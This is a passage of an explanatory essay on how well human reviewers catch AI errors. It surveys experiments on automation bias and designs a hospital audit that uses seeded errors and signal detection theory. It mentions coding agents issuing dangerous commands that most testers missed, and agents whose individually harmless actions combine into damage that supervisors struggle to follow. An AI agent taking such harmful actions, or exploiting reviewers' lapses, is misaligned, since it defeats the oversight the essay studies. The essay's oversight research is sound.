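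The answers this group gave before seeing the AI's recommendation help explain why. Their accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so tiredness is unlikely to have caused the decline. But the group's confidence in these answers fell, and it fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that many of them, when they disagreed with the AI, concluded that they were wrong themselves.

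A calculation with one invented number shows that this conclusion could be quite reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. If they disagree about a sound, and their mistakes are independent, the odds that the AI is right are

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1

The physician should defer to the AI. But if the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50 per cent without the physician knowing, the odds become 3 to 1 in the physician's favour. Forming a view first gives the physician an independent answer, but it does not show whether the AI's accuracy has dropped.

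The procedure did not tell participants which of their answers were right, so they had little information to work with. But people may miss errors even with feedback. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not. The physicians treated a series of patients and could have learned from the results that both groups responded equally, but they continued to trust the AI's classification. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect on anyone, and Vinas and colleagues report that the physicians did not notice that either.

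These physicians had to find the pattern themselves, one patient at a time, whereas scientists and filter officers did that work for the Chain Home crews.

### Some errors are easier to see than others

Other experiments tested people with an AI that did not change. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 US online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of task. Some figures contained a wrong digit. Others came from the wrong year or emissions category, or broke one of the rules for what counted, although every screen showed those rules at the bottom.

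Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 online participants four difficult two-choice questions each. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, before deciding. They knew it was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

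The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Task | Reviewers | Share of the AI's errors they caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | 48 physicians and final-year students | 58% | Schlicker and colleagues |
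| Emissions figures | 2,784 online workers | 82% for a wrong digit, about 77% for the wrong year or category, 31% for a broken rule | Beck and colleagues |
| Law, medicine and Lojban | 192 online participants | 38% | Recchia and colleagues |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the middle group, 46% for the most experienced | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Dangerous commands from a coding agent | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% | Anthropic |

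The 38 per cent is calculated from Recchia and colleagues' counts. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly, and 72 of them still got it right. This overstates how often participants caught the AI's error, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI had switched to the right answer by the time the participant consulted it.

Several of these results are worse than tossing a coin. Guessing would have scored below 50 per cent on the mammogram ratings, which had more than two categories, but the 38 and 31 per cent results both come from questions with two possible answers. For the 31 per cent result, workers only had to mark a figure as correct or incorrect. In these two cases, the wrong suggestion probably drew people away from answers they might have reached without it.

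The results for emissions figures also show why a single hit rate can mislead. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which 80 are wrong digits and 20 are broken rules. Reviewers as good as these workers would catch about 72. If the developer then fixes 75 of the wrong digits, leaving 5 wrong digits and all 20 broken rules, the same reviewers would catch about 10 of the remaining 25 errors. The hit rate falls from 72 to 41 per cent, although the reviewers are no worse and the number of missed errors has fallen from about 28 to about 15.

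### Causes in the person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides the conditions for effective oversight into human, technical and organisational factors, and the causes of missed errors fall into much the same groups.

Automation bias is the best-known human cause of missed errors, but it is hard to separate from a general reluctance to change an existing answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates the two with an experiment on 1,339 Greek teachers. The teachers saw a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The screen listed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI had.

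When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had graded the work, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds, the distance from the fair mark was 22 per cent larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

So the label had a fairly small effect. The original mark was three points out, and both groups left about half of that error in place, even with the right answers in front of them. When the mark was too generous, they left around 60 per cent. Kindness might explain why a teacher would leave a generous mark alone, but not why they would leave a harsh one. Much of what looks like automation bias here would also have happened with a human colleague's mistake.

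Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it was competent. This explanation is less convincing because the teachers, on average, rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and they gave these ratings after choosing their marks.

People also differ in how readily they accept an AI's answer. Beck and colleagues surveyed many of the workers about their attitudes to AI a week before their experiment. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Because the survey came first, the task cannot have caused the attitudes, but sceptics may have differed from enthusiasts in other ways that explain the result.

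Looking for evidence does not necessarily help, because people tend to notice what supports the answer they already have. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. After the research they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

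Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They scored 73 per cent on average, while the freelancers with the AI scored 73 or 74, depending on their instructions. But the ten people's scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two scored 50 and 58. The AI's answers may have raised the weakest researchers' scores and lowered the best researchers' scores, but ten people are too few to be sure.

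Training does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version did not. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

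**Vigilance** is an older concern that comes from radar. During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine aircraft were missing contacts, and the RAF wanted to know how long a watch should last. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. In results he published in 1948, the share of double steps they caught fell by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour.

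A reviewer who approves hundreds of correct outputs between errors is in a similar position, although reading a prescription is more interesting than watching a pointer. None of the recent experiments lasted long enough to test whether reviewers' vigilance declines in the same way. Participants in the heart-sound experiment classified 40 recordings with a chance to rest halfway, and the online workers checked only ten tables. The low score of Anthropic's testers is consistent with a decline in vigilance, but they might also have missed the dangerous command at the start of the session.

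Reviewers who rarely do the task themselves may also lose the skill they need to spot errors. The best-known evidence is an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. After clinics in Poland introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, physicians working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before. Other changes at the clinics over the same period may explain the drop. If physicians did lose skill, asking them to examine each case before they see the AI's answer could still be useful practice, even though it did not help in the heart-sound experiment.

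### Causes in the display

A reviewer can judge an output only from what the screen shows. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." When a human colleague hesitates, the reviewer is warned that the case is difficult. When software presents every answer in the same way, the reviewer has to decide without that warning which cases deserve more time.

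Showing reviewers the AI's confidence can make them less careful, even though it seems an obvious remedy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident. This is a sensible way to save time if the AI's confidence is justified, but if it is sometimes confident and wrong, reviewers will pay the least attention to those errors.

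The 96 per cent figure in the heart-sound experiment may have done similar harm. A careful developer would provide such a figure, but it described the AI's past performance, and participants had no display of its current performance. In the last block, the mismatch between sound and picture should have alerted them, but their accuracy was still only 58 per cent.

Recchia and colleagues had more success when they had half of their 192 participants read an argument for each answer, both written by GPT-4, before talking to GPT-3.5. These participants moved less towards GPT-3.5's answer than the others did, and were more accurate on questions it had got wrong. The result was exploratory, and the improvement in overall accuracy, from 69 to 73 per cent, was too small to rule out chance.

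Extra information does not always help reviewers. In the study with the freelancers, half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They did no better than the rest, and slightly worse in the first wave. Experts judged only about 40 per cent of the questions likely to be useful, and a reviewer who follows a poor checklist has less time for their own ideas.

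How reviewers have to report errors also affects how many they catch. Beck and colleagues asked some workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply a correction missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same. An organisation that worries mainly about missed errors might do better to let reviewers flag a problem with a single button and leave the correction to someone else.

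### Causes in the organisation

Researchers know less about organisational causes because most experiments remove them. Participants usually work alone, have enough time, and are free to overrule the AI.

Two experiments offered reviewers bonuses for accuracy, and neither showed that the money improved review. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers 75 pence if they finished in the most accurate tenth, and found no effect. They think the workers may already have been trying hard, leaving little room for improvement. Recchia and colleagues offered some freelancers a much larger bonus of $15 for each correct answer, but the freelancers' confidence in the AI's wrong answers still rose after research. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have encouraged more thorough research, but they changed the instructions at the same time, so its effect is hard to isolate. Neither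 experiment tested the incentive to finish quickly, which is more common at work.

The evidence on **time** is mixed. In the emissions experiment, workers' total time was almost unrelated to their accuracy in a simple comparison. After the researchers adjusted for differences between workers, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. People who choose to work slowly may differ from people who have more time, so these results cannot predict what would happen if a manager halved a reviewer's workload.

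Requiring review does not ensure that it is thorough. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a tool for reviewing scientific literature that required the user to approve each stage before it continued. Of 63 people who tried it for about 15 minutes, 35 per cent reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more. These opinions, given after a short trial, do not show whether anyone skipped a check, but people who adopt an AI to save time have a reason to check it less.

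The effect of a reviewer's authority on catching errors is almost untested. The teachers and physicians in these experiments could change any answer without having to explain why, and they still missed errors. A junior employee who has to justify each objection to a manager would probably object less often, much as low rank seems to have held back Fighter Command's early filterers.

### When review helps, and when it does harm

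The best field data comes from recruitment. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a CV database. Recruiters could look through this list before doing their own search, but they ignored it for 37 per cent of the jobs.

The researchers compared how likely women and men were to be selected. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman was 70 per cent as likely to be selected as a man.

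| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human involved | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the list and then searching | 0.85 |

Human review therefore made the results more equal, even though recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender. The ratio was higher among candidates whose details recruiters opened than among those they glanced at, and higher still among those they contacted, which suggests that closer attention helped.

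But recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the last two rows of the table may reflect different kinds of job. There is stronger evidence for the improvement over the AI's own recommendations, because it also appears when comparing only jobs where recruiters checked the list. However, a more equal list is not necessarily more accurate. Jobindex does not know who was hired, so nobody can count how many of the AI's mistakes the recruiters caught.

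Reviewers can also do harm through *overcorrection*, which means rejecting good advice. One of the emissions figures Beck and colleagues used was correct, but workers needed to understand a technical distinction to see why, and only 21 per cent accepted it.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images of the ear, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. They corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so the AI helped considerably overall. When clinicians disagreed with the AI and rejected its recommendation, they were right only 32 per cent of the time. More surprisingly, in 33 of the 46 cases where they changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, the AI had agreed with their original answer, so automation bias cannot have been the cause.

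Whether review improves accuracy depends on the balance between these two kinds of mistake. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's hit rate, and *f* the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. If every objection to a wrong output puts it right, and every objection to a correct one spoils it, then

change in accuracy = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

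In the experiment with GPT-3.5, the AI was wrong 25 per cent of the time (*e*) and participants caught 38 per cent of its errors (*h*). The overall scores imply that they also rejected about 18 per cent of its correct answers (*f*). They gained about 9 percentage points by catching errors and lost about 13 by rejecting correct answers. Their final score was 71 per cent, up from 55 before they consulted the AI but below the 75 they would have scored by always agreeing with it.

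Schlicker and colleagues point out that successful review could mean doing better than the AI alone, or doing no worse than the reviewers would have done without it. In the later blocks of their experiment, participants were more accurate than the failing AI but less accurate than people who listened without it. A hospital with similar results that measured only whether its physicians improved on the AI would have concluded that review was working.

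Some studies have found little benefit from combining people with AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians who used it gained only a small part of its advantage. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted teams outperformed AI-led teams but not human-only teams when checking whether social science research could be reproduced. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy.

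This result seems to contradict the heart-sound experiment, where people lost confidence in their own judgement too easily. The two results are compatible if people are poor at telling when the AI is more reliable than they are. They would then defer too much in some cases and too little in others, and telling them to trust AI less would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

### What testing the model would miss

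Testing the AI alone would have revealed the failure in the heart-sound experiment faster than the physicians did. Anyone who ran it on ten recordings with known diagnoses and saw ten wrong answers would have switched it off. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems for this kind of malfunction, because they can check results across many patients more easily than a busy physician can.

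But the same test could not have shown that physicians would keep following the AI, or that their confidence in their own hearing would fall. In the experiment with teachers, everyone who marked the same piece of work saw the same wrong mark, so no test of the grader's output could have predicted that the AI label would matter. Testing the model also cannot show whether reviewers are tired or out of practice, whether they object less when asked to supply a correction, or whether they have the authority to object.

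Testing a model on its own can reveal only some display problems. Engineers can check whether an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but they need reviewers to find out whether a high confidence figure makes people stop looking for errors. Similarly, a model test can show that most of the remaining errors break a rule, but it cannot show that reviewers catch only 31 per cent of such errors.

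### Do the results apply to current systems?

Most of these experiments used old models or none. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. In the heart-sound, emissions and mammogram experiments, researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves, so the results depend on what people expected of AI at the time but not on any particular model. Schlicker and colleagues collected their data between October 2023 and May 2024, and people who have since used much better systems may trust AI more.

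Errors have probably become harder to catch. Participants who outdid GPT-3.5 often did so by questioning it until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent. As models stop making obvious slips, a larger share of the remaining errors will also take real understanding to catch, and the online workers usually missed errors of that kind.

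Errors are also rarer than in the experiments, where between 10 and 100 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong, so false alarms matter more. If an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches three-quarters of its errors, the formula above implies that review reduces accuracy once the reviewer rejects more than about 1.5 per cent of the correct outputs. The participants who used GPT-3.5 rejected about 18 per cent of the correct outputs.

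That calculation is too pessimistic for many workplaces. A mistaken objection often sends the case to someone else, which causes a delay but does not make the answer wrong. Some errors also matter more than others, and it may be worth questioning a hundred safe commands to stop one that would delete a company's data.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns AI agents. In nearly all of these experiments, people judged one short answer at a time and could have found a better one. A developer who supervises an agent has to follow a long series of actions, which may be harmless individually but damaging in combination. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is closer to this kind of supervision, but it showed each tester only one dangerous action, and the danger was clear.

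## How would such an audit of AI review be carried out?

An audit has to start from one particular review chain. In this invented example, a hospital group uses an AI to read referral letters from family doctors and mark each patient as urgent or routine. The AI reads 4,000 letters a week and makes a serious mistake in 40 of them, marking the patient as routine when they need to see a specialist soon.

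A selection rule sends 1,000 of the letters to a desk where four nurses check them. A nurse who disagrees with the AI flags the letter, a specialist decides who is right, and a clerk changes the booking if necessary. The booking system sends out the day's appointments at six every evening, so corrections have to arrive before then.

At the start, the hospital knows that the nurses flag about 115 letters a week, but not how many mistakes the AI makes, so the nurses could be catching nearly every mistake or hardly any. To find out, the auditors adapt the steps of the Chain Home study. They map the review chain, watch real shifts, insert deliberate errors, vary the workload, find where errors are missed, change one stage and test again.

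### Mapping the chain and watching the desk

For each stage, the auditors write down who acts, what they can see and change, how long they have, and what record they leave. The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* covers most of these points. The map should include letters that arrive at awkward times. If the nurses go home at five and the appointments go out at six, a letter that arrives at half past five may have no reviewer.

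The auditors must also define a serious error before they see any results, or they may be tempted to excuse misses as borderline cases. This is harder when the output is unfair rather than inaccurate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that anyone looking for unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. The hospital might require that patients with the same symptoms get the same category, or that the AI misses the same share of urgent patients in every district. An AI could meet one of these standards and fail the other, and a nurse who reads one letter at a time cannot check the second standard.

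The auditors then sit at the desk for two weeks, including Monday mornings, when the weekend's letters arrive together. Suppose they notice that the screen shows only the AI's category and a short summary, and that a nurse has to open the full letter in another window. The log shows that nurses open the full letter 60 per cent of the time in ordinary hours and 20 per cent in busy ones. The auditors should also check the log for earlier weeks, because people may work more carefully when someone is watching.

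### Seeding errors

The auditors could look for real mistakes among the letters that the nurses have already handled. But only 24 of the 1,000 letters at the desk each week are seriously wrong, so specialists would have to reread about 4,200 letters to find 100 mistakes. Similarly, *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), a test of error detection in research papers, notes that there are few large collections of papers whose authors have acknowledged mistakes.

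Seeding errors is quicker. The auditors copy an old letter about a patient who turned out to need urgent care, and change the identifying details. Two specialists confirm that the letter alone justifies an urgent appointment. The auditors then attach the category "routine" and a summary like the ones that accompany the AI's real mistakes. The hospital should still have specialists reread a random sample of ordinary letters, because the AI may make kinds of mistake that nobody thought to seed.

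Nurses might recognise the seeds by some accidental sign, such as an unfamiliar doctor's name. To check for this, the auditors can show a nurse from another hospital 50 seeds and 50 real mistakes in random order, and ask which are which. Someone guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3 per cent of the time, so if the nurse scored that high, the auditors would need to revise the seeds.

Airports already use a similar method. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes a system that adds pictures of guns, bombs and other threats to X-ray images of real bags. The system makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that a screener who detects a fictional threat learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below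 a set standard must take remedial training.

Rarity matters because people miss a larger share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when 50 per cent do, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. When targets are rare, people also raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. The experiments with probe trials showed that planted targets can improve the detection of rare real ones.

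That would be good for patients, but the audit may then overstate how well the nurses do when nobody is seeding errors. The hospital can limit this problem by seeding few errors. Twenty a week raise the share of wrong letters at the desk from 2.4 to 4.3 per cent, whereas five hundred would raise it to 35 per cent and make the nurses' job unlike their usual one.

The hospital should also be more cautious than the airports about monthly scores. With twenty seeds a week, each nurse sees about twenty a month. A nurse who catches 70 per cent of errors on average would score 60 per cent or less in 23 per cent of months by chance.

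### What happened when researchers planted errors in medical papers

The best-known test of expert reviewers was published in 2008. Researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one error or none.

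In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the test with 15 language models. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that the team used the original papers and a second set of clinical trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. The newer papers reduced the risk that the models had memorised the answers. Two other AI models, which were not told who had written the reviews, scored them against a fixed answer key.

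According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the models found between 53 and 96 per cent of the errors, while the human reviewers found 27 per cent. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99 per cent of the errors in the newer papers. No model took more than about 16 minutes per paper on average.

The results are good evidence that current models can find errors of these types. They are weaker evidence about how AI compares with people, because the human figure comes from the 2008 reviewers, who were judging each paper as a whole and did not know that it contained deliberate errors. The computational biologist Heng Li makes a similar objection in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). He agrees that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks the test has little in common with ordinary peer review.

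Li also describes an AI review that made more than 30 separate points about one paper. A reviewer who complains about nearly everything will find most of the planted errors, so a hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) comes closer to measuring both. Four models reviewed 200 articles from 20 leading journals and recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for every article, and another for only 17.5 per cent. Some of the harsh verdicts may have been fair, since good journals also publish flawed papers. But when Hamroun planted one flaw in each article, the models found only between 17.0 and 60.5 per cent of the planted flaws.

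The best model in one study found 60.5 per cent of the errors, while the best in the other, which appeared the same month, found 99 per cent. The difference may come from the models, their instructions or the errors. The hospital should describe its seeds whenever it publishes a hit rate, because the same nurses could score much higher on an easier set.

The hospital can estimate its false-alarm rate with little extra work because a specialist already judges every flagged letter. Suppose the specialists reject about 98 of the nurses' flags a week. Nearly all of the 1,000 letters at the desk are correct, so the false-alarm rate is about 10 per cent.

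### Keeping seeded errors away from patients

Each seed should have its own fictional patient, so that the auditors never alter a real person's record. If the nurses miss a seed, it will move towards the booking system like any other letter, and the hospital needs two ways to stop it:

- Each seed carries a hidden tag, and the booking system refuses to send an appointment for any record with that tag.
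- An auditor who does not work at the desk keeps a list of the day's seeds and accounts for each one before six o'clock. If one is missing, the appointments wait until someone finds it.

The auditors should test the tag with a few dummy records before giving the nurses any seeds. They also have to keep the seeds out of waiting-time statistics and the AI developer's training data. Otherwise the developer might train the next version on deliberate mistakes.

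If a nurse who flagged a seed were told immediately that it was a test, as airport screeners are, nobody would find out whether the specialist and the clerk would have corrected it in time. The nurse should be told only after the clerk has changed the booking, or at six o'clock if nobody has. Everyone must treat a suspicious letter as real until then.

The nurses should know in advance that the audit will include seeded errors, but not which letters contain them or when those letters will arrive. They also need to know what the hospital will do with the results, because a nurse who expects punishment for every miss has a good reason to flag almost everything.

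Seeds take up time that nurses could spend on real patients. Twenty seeds a week, at six minutes each, take two hours, which is little compared with the 100 hours the desk spends on real letters. The auditors should stop adding seeds if an unexpected rush leaves too many real letters waiting.

### Are the nurses less able to see errors, or less willing to flag them?

To measure the effect of workload, the auditors choose mornings at random and give two of the four nurses other duties, so that each remaining nurse receives twice as many letters an hour. Comparing busy Monday mornings with other days would not isolate this effect, because the weekend's letters may also be more difficult. In the afternoon, the two nurses who were given other duties recheck that morning's real letters, so that the experiment does not harm patients.

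Suppose the nurses catch 70 per cent of seeded errors in ordinary hours and 50 per cent in busy ones. In busy hours they may be worse at telling wrong letters from correct ones, or they may tell them apart equally well but want stronger evidence before they flag one. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

In the 1940s and early 1950s, American engineers and mathematicians developed signal detection theory to decide whether a radar signal was an echo or only noise, and psychologists soon applied its mathematics to human perception. Chain Home operators had to make this decision whenever they saw a flicker on the tube, but the theory came too late to help them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply it to people who check AI, and distinguish their *sensitivity* (how well they can detect errors) from their *response bias* (how readily they report them). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026)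 uses the theory to study language models that act as overseers.

In the simplest version, each letter gives the nurse an impression of how likely the AI is to be wrong. The impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones, which overlap because some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The nurse flags every letter whose impression is above some threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of the "correct" curve above the threshold, and the hit rate is the share of the "wrong" curve above it.

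The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.70) is 0.524 and *z*(0.10) is −1.282. The distance between the centres of the two curves, called *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the nurse can tell wrong outputs from correct ones:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The second measure, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

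*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A positive *c* means that the nurse leans towards accepting the AI's output, and a negative one means that the nurse leans towards flagging it. In ordinary hours, *d*′ is 0.524 + 1.282, or 1.81. In busy hours, the meaning of the lower hit rate depends on the false-alarm rate:

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
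| Ordinary hours | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Busy hours, if false alarms stay the same | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Busy hours, if false alarms also fall | 0.50 | 0.036 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

If the false-alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, the nurses have become worse at recognising errors. They need no more evidence than before to flag a letter, but *c* still rises because the two curves are closer together, which puts the midpoint between them further below the threshold. The auditors should therefore look at *d*′ first.

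If the false-alarm rate falls to 3.6 per cent, the nurses can still recognise errors almost exactly as well as before, but have become more reluctant to flag them. People also become more reluctant to report targets when targets are rare, but here the reason may be that each flag requires a written explanation.

Suppose the auditors find the first pattern and see a likely reason in the log. Nurses caught 90 per cent of seeds when they opened the full letter and 40 per cent when they relied on the summary. They opened 60 per cent of letters in ordinary hours but only 20 per cent in busy hours, so their overall hit rate fell from 70 per cent to 50 per cent. Nurses might not catch 90 per cent if they opened every letter, because they may already open the ones that look suspicious.

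The distinction also matters for the specialists' workload. The hospital could ask the nurses to flag letters more readily until they catch 90 per cent of errors. With *d*′ still at 1.81, the false-alarm rate would rise to 30 per cent, and the specialists would have to reject about 290 flags a week instead of 98. If better information raised *d*′ to 2.56, the nurses could catch 90 per cent with no more false alarms than now.

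These calculations rely on the two curves having the same width. If they don't, a change in the nurses' threshold can look like a change in their ability. The auditors can check whether the widths are equal by asking the nurses to rate how suspicious each letter is from one to five. Each point on the scale can serve as a separate threshold, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the widths are equal, *d*′ should be about the same at every threshold.

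### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the nurses catch 70 of 100 seeds in ordinary hours. Their true hit rate could easily be a little higher or lower. If *p* is the share they catch and *n* is the number of seeds, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error here is 9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 61 and 79 per cent. Four times as many seeds would halve the margin.

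Comparing two conditions takes more seeds than measuring one. If the detection rate falls from 70 per cent in ordinary hours to 50 per cent in busy hours, with 100 seeds in each, the true fall is probably between 7 and 33 points. With 50 seeds in each, it is probably between 1 and 39 points. At twenty seeds a week, the 200-seed test takes ten weeks.

To tell poorer discrimination from reluctance to flag errors, the auditors also need an accurate false-alarm rate, which they can estimate from the hundreds of correct outputs the desk produces each week. With 400 correct outputs in each condition, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a rate of 10 per cent and 2 points for a rate of 3.6 per cent. The margin for *d*′ would be about 0.3, mostly because there are only 100 seeds in each condition.

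The true uncertainty is somewhat greater. A hundred seeds split among four nurses provide less information than a hundred split among a hundred nurses, because one unusually good or bad nurse affects a quarter of the results. The hospital also cannot assume that new staff will do as well.

Showing that reviewers almost never miss an error takes far more evidence. If their true miss rate were 1 per cent, the chance that they would catch all of *n* seeds would be 0.99 to the power of *n*, which first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 299. So the hospital needs about 300 seeds, with no misses, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. If the nurses miss one, it needs about 470. A perfect score on 20 seeds is still compatible with a miss rate of almost 14 per cent.

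### Locating the losses

The auditors now follow the 40 serious errors through the whole chain. The selection rule sends 60 per cent of them to a nurse, the nurses spot 70 per cent of those, and the specialists and clerk correct 80 per cent of the ones that the nurses spot before six o'clock:

40 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 13.4

The hospital therefore stops about 13 of the 40 errors. Of the other 27, 16 never reach a nurse, the nurses miss about 7, and 3 or 4 are still waiting for a correction when the appointments go out. If busy hours account for only a fifth of the letters, the average hit rate would be 66 per cent and the hospital would still stop about 13.

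The auditors can compare the benefit of improving each stage to 90 per cent:

| Stage improved to 90 per cent | Errors that reach a nurse | Errors that nurses spot | Errors stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 17 | 13 |
| Correction in time | 24 | 17 | 15 |
| Spotting | 24 | 22 | 17 |
| Selection | 36 | 25 | 20 |

Improving selection helps most because selection is the weakest stage, and a hospital that studied only its nurses would have missed this. Raising selection from 60 to 90 per cent would stop 50 per cent more errors, whereas raising spotting from 70 to 90 per cent would stop about 29 per cent more.

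But the auditors should not trust the 60 per cent figure too much. The selection rule is software, so they can run it on several hundred seeds without involving any staff, but the result depends on how closely the seeds resemble real mistakes. They can also have specialists reread 1,000 of the unselected letters. If the specialists find five serious errors, all 3,000 unselected letters probably contain about 15, though the number could be anywhere from 5 to 35.

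Improving selection would also increase the workload. Suppose the rule has to send 2,000 letters a week instead of 1,000 to include 36 of the 40 errors. If the same four nurses check them all and their hit rate falls to the busy-hour level of 50 per cent, the hospital will stop about 14 errors, only one more than it does now. If their hit rate falls below 47 per cent, the hospital will stop fewer errors than it does now.

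The specialists would have more work too. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 2,000 letters produce almost 200 false alarms a week, twice as many as before. At five minutes each, these would take the specialists 16 hours instead of 8, and more of the real corrections may miss the deadline. The hospital should therefore count on 20 only if it also provides enough nurses and specialists to handle the extra letters.

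### Choosing a remedy

Different findings call for different remedies, and an organisation that has not located the fault may easily choose the wrong one.

| Finding | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Many errors never reach a reviewer | Change the selection rule, and add staff if it sends more cases |
| *d*′ is low at every workload | Show reviewers better evidence, or use reviewers with more expertise |
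| *d*′ falls only in busy hours | Limit the number of cases per reviewer, or spread the work over the day |
| *d*′ stays the same but *c* rises | Make flagging easier, and give regular feedback on seeded errors |
| Reviewers miss one type of error | Train them on it, or have software check for it |
| Reviewers spot errors but corrections arrive late | Delay the output, or let reviewers stop it themselves |
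| Too many errors still get through after improvements | Stop relying on review as the safeguard |

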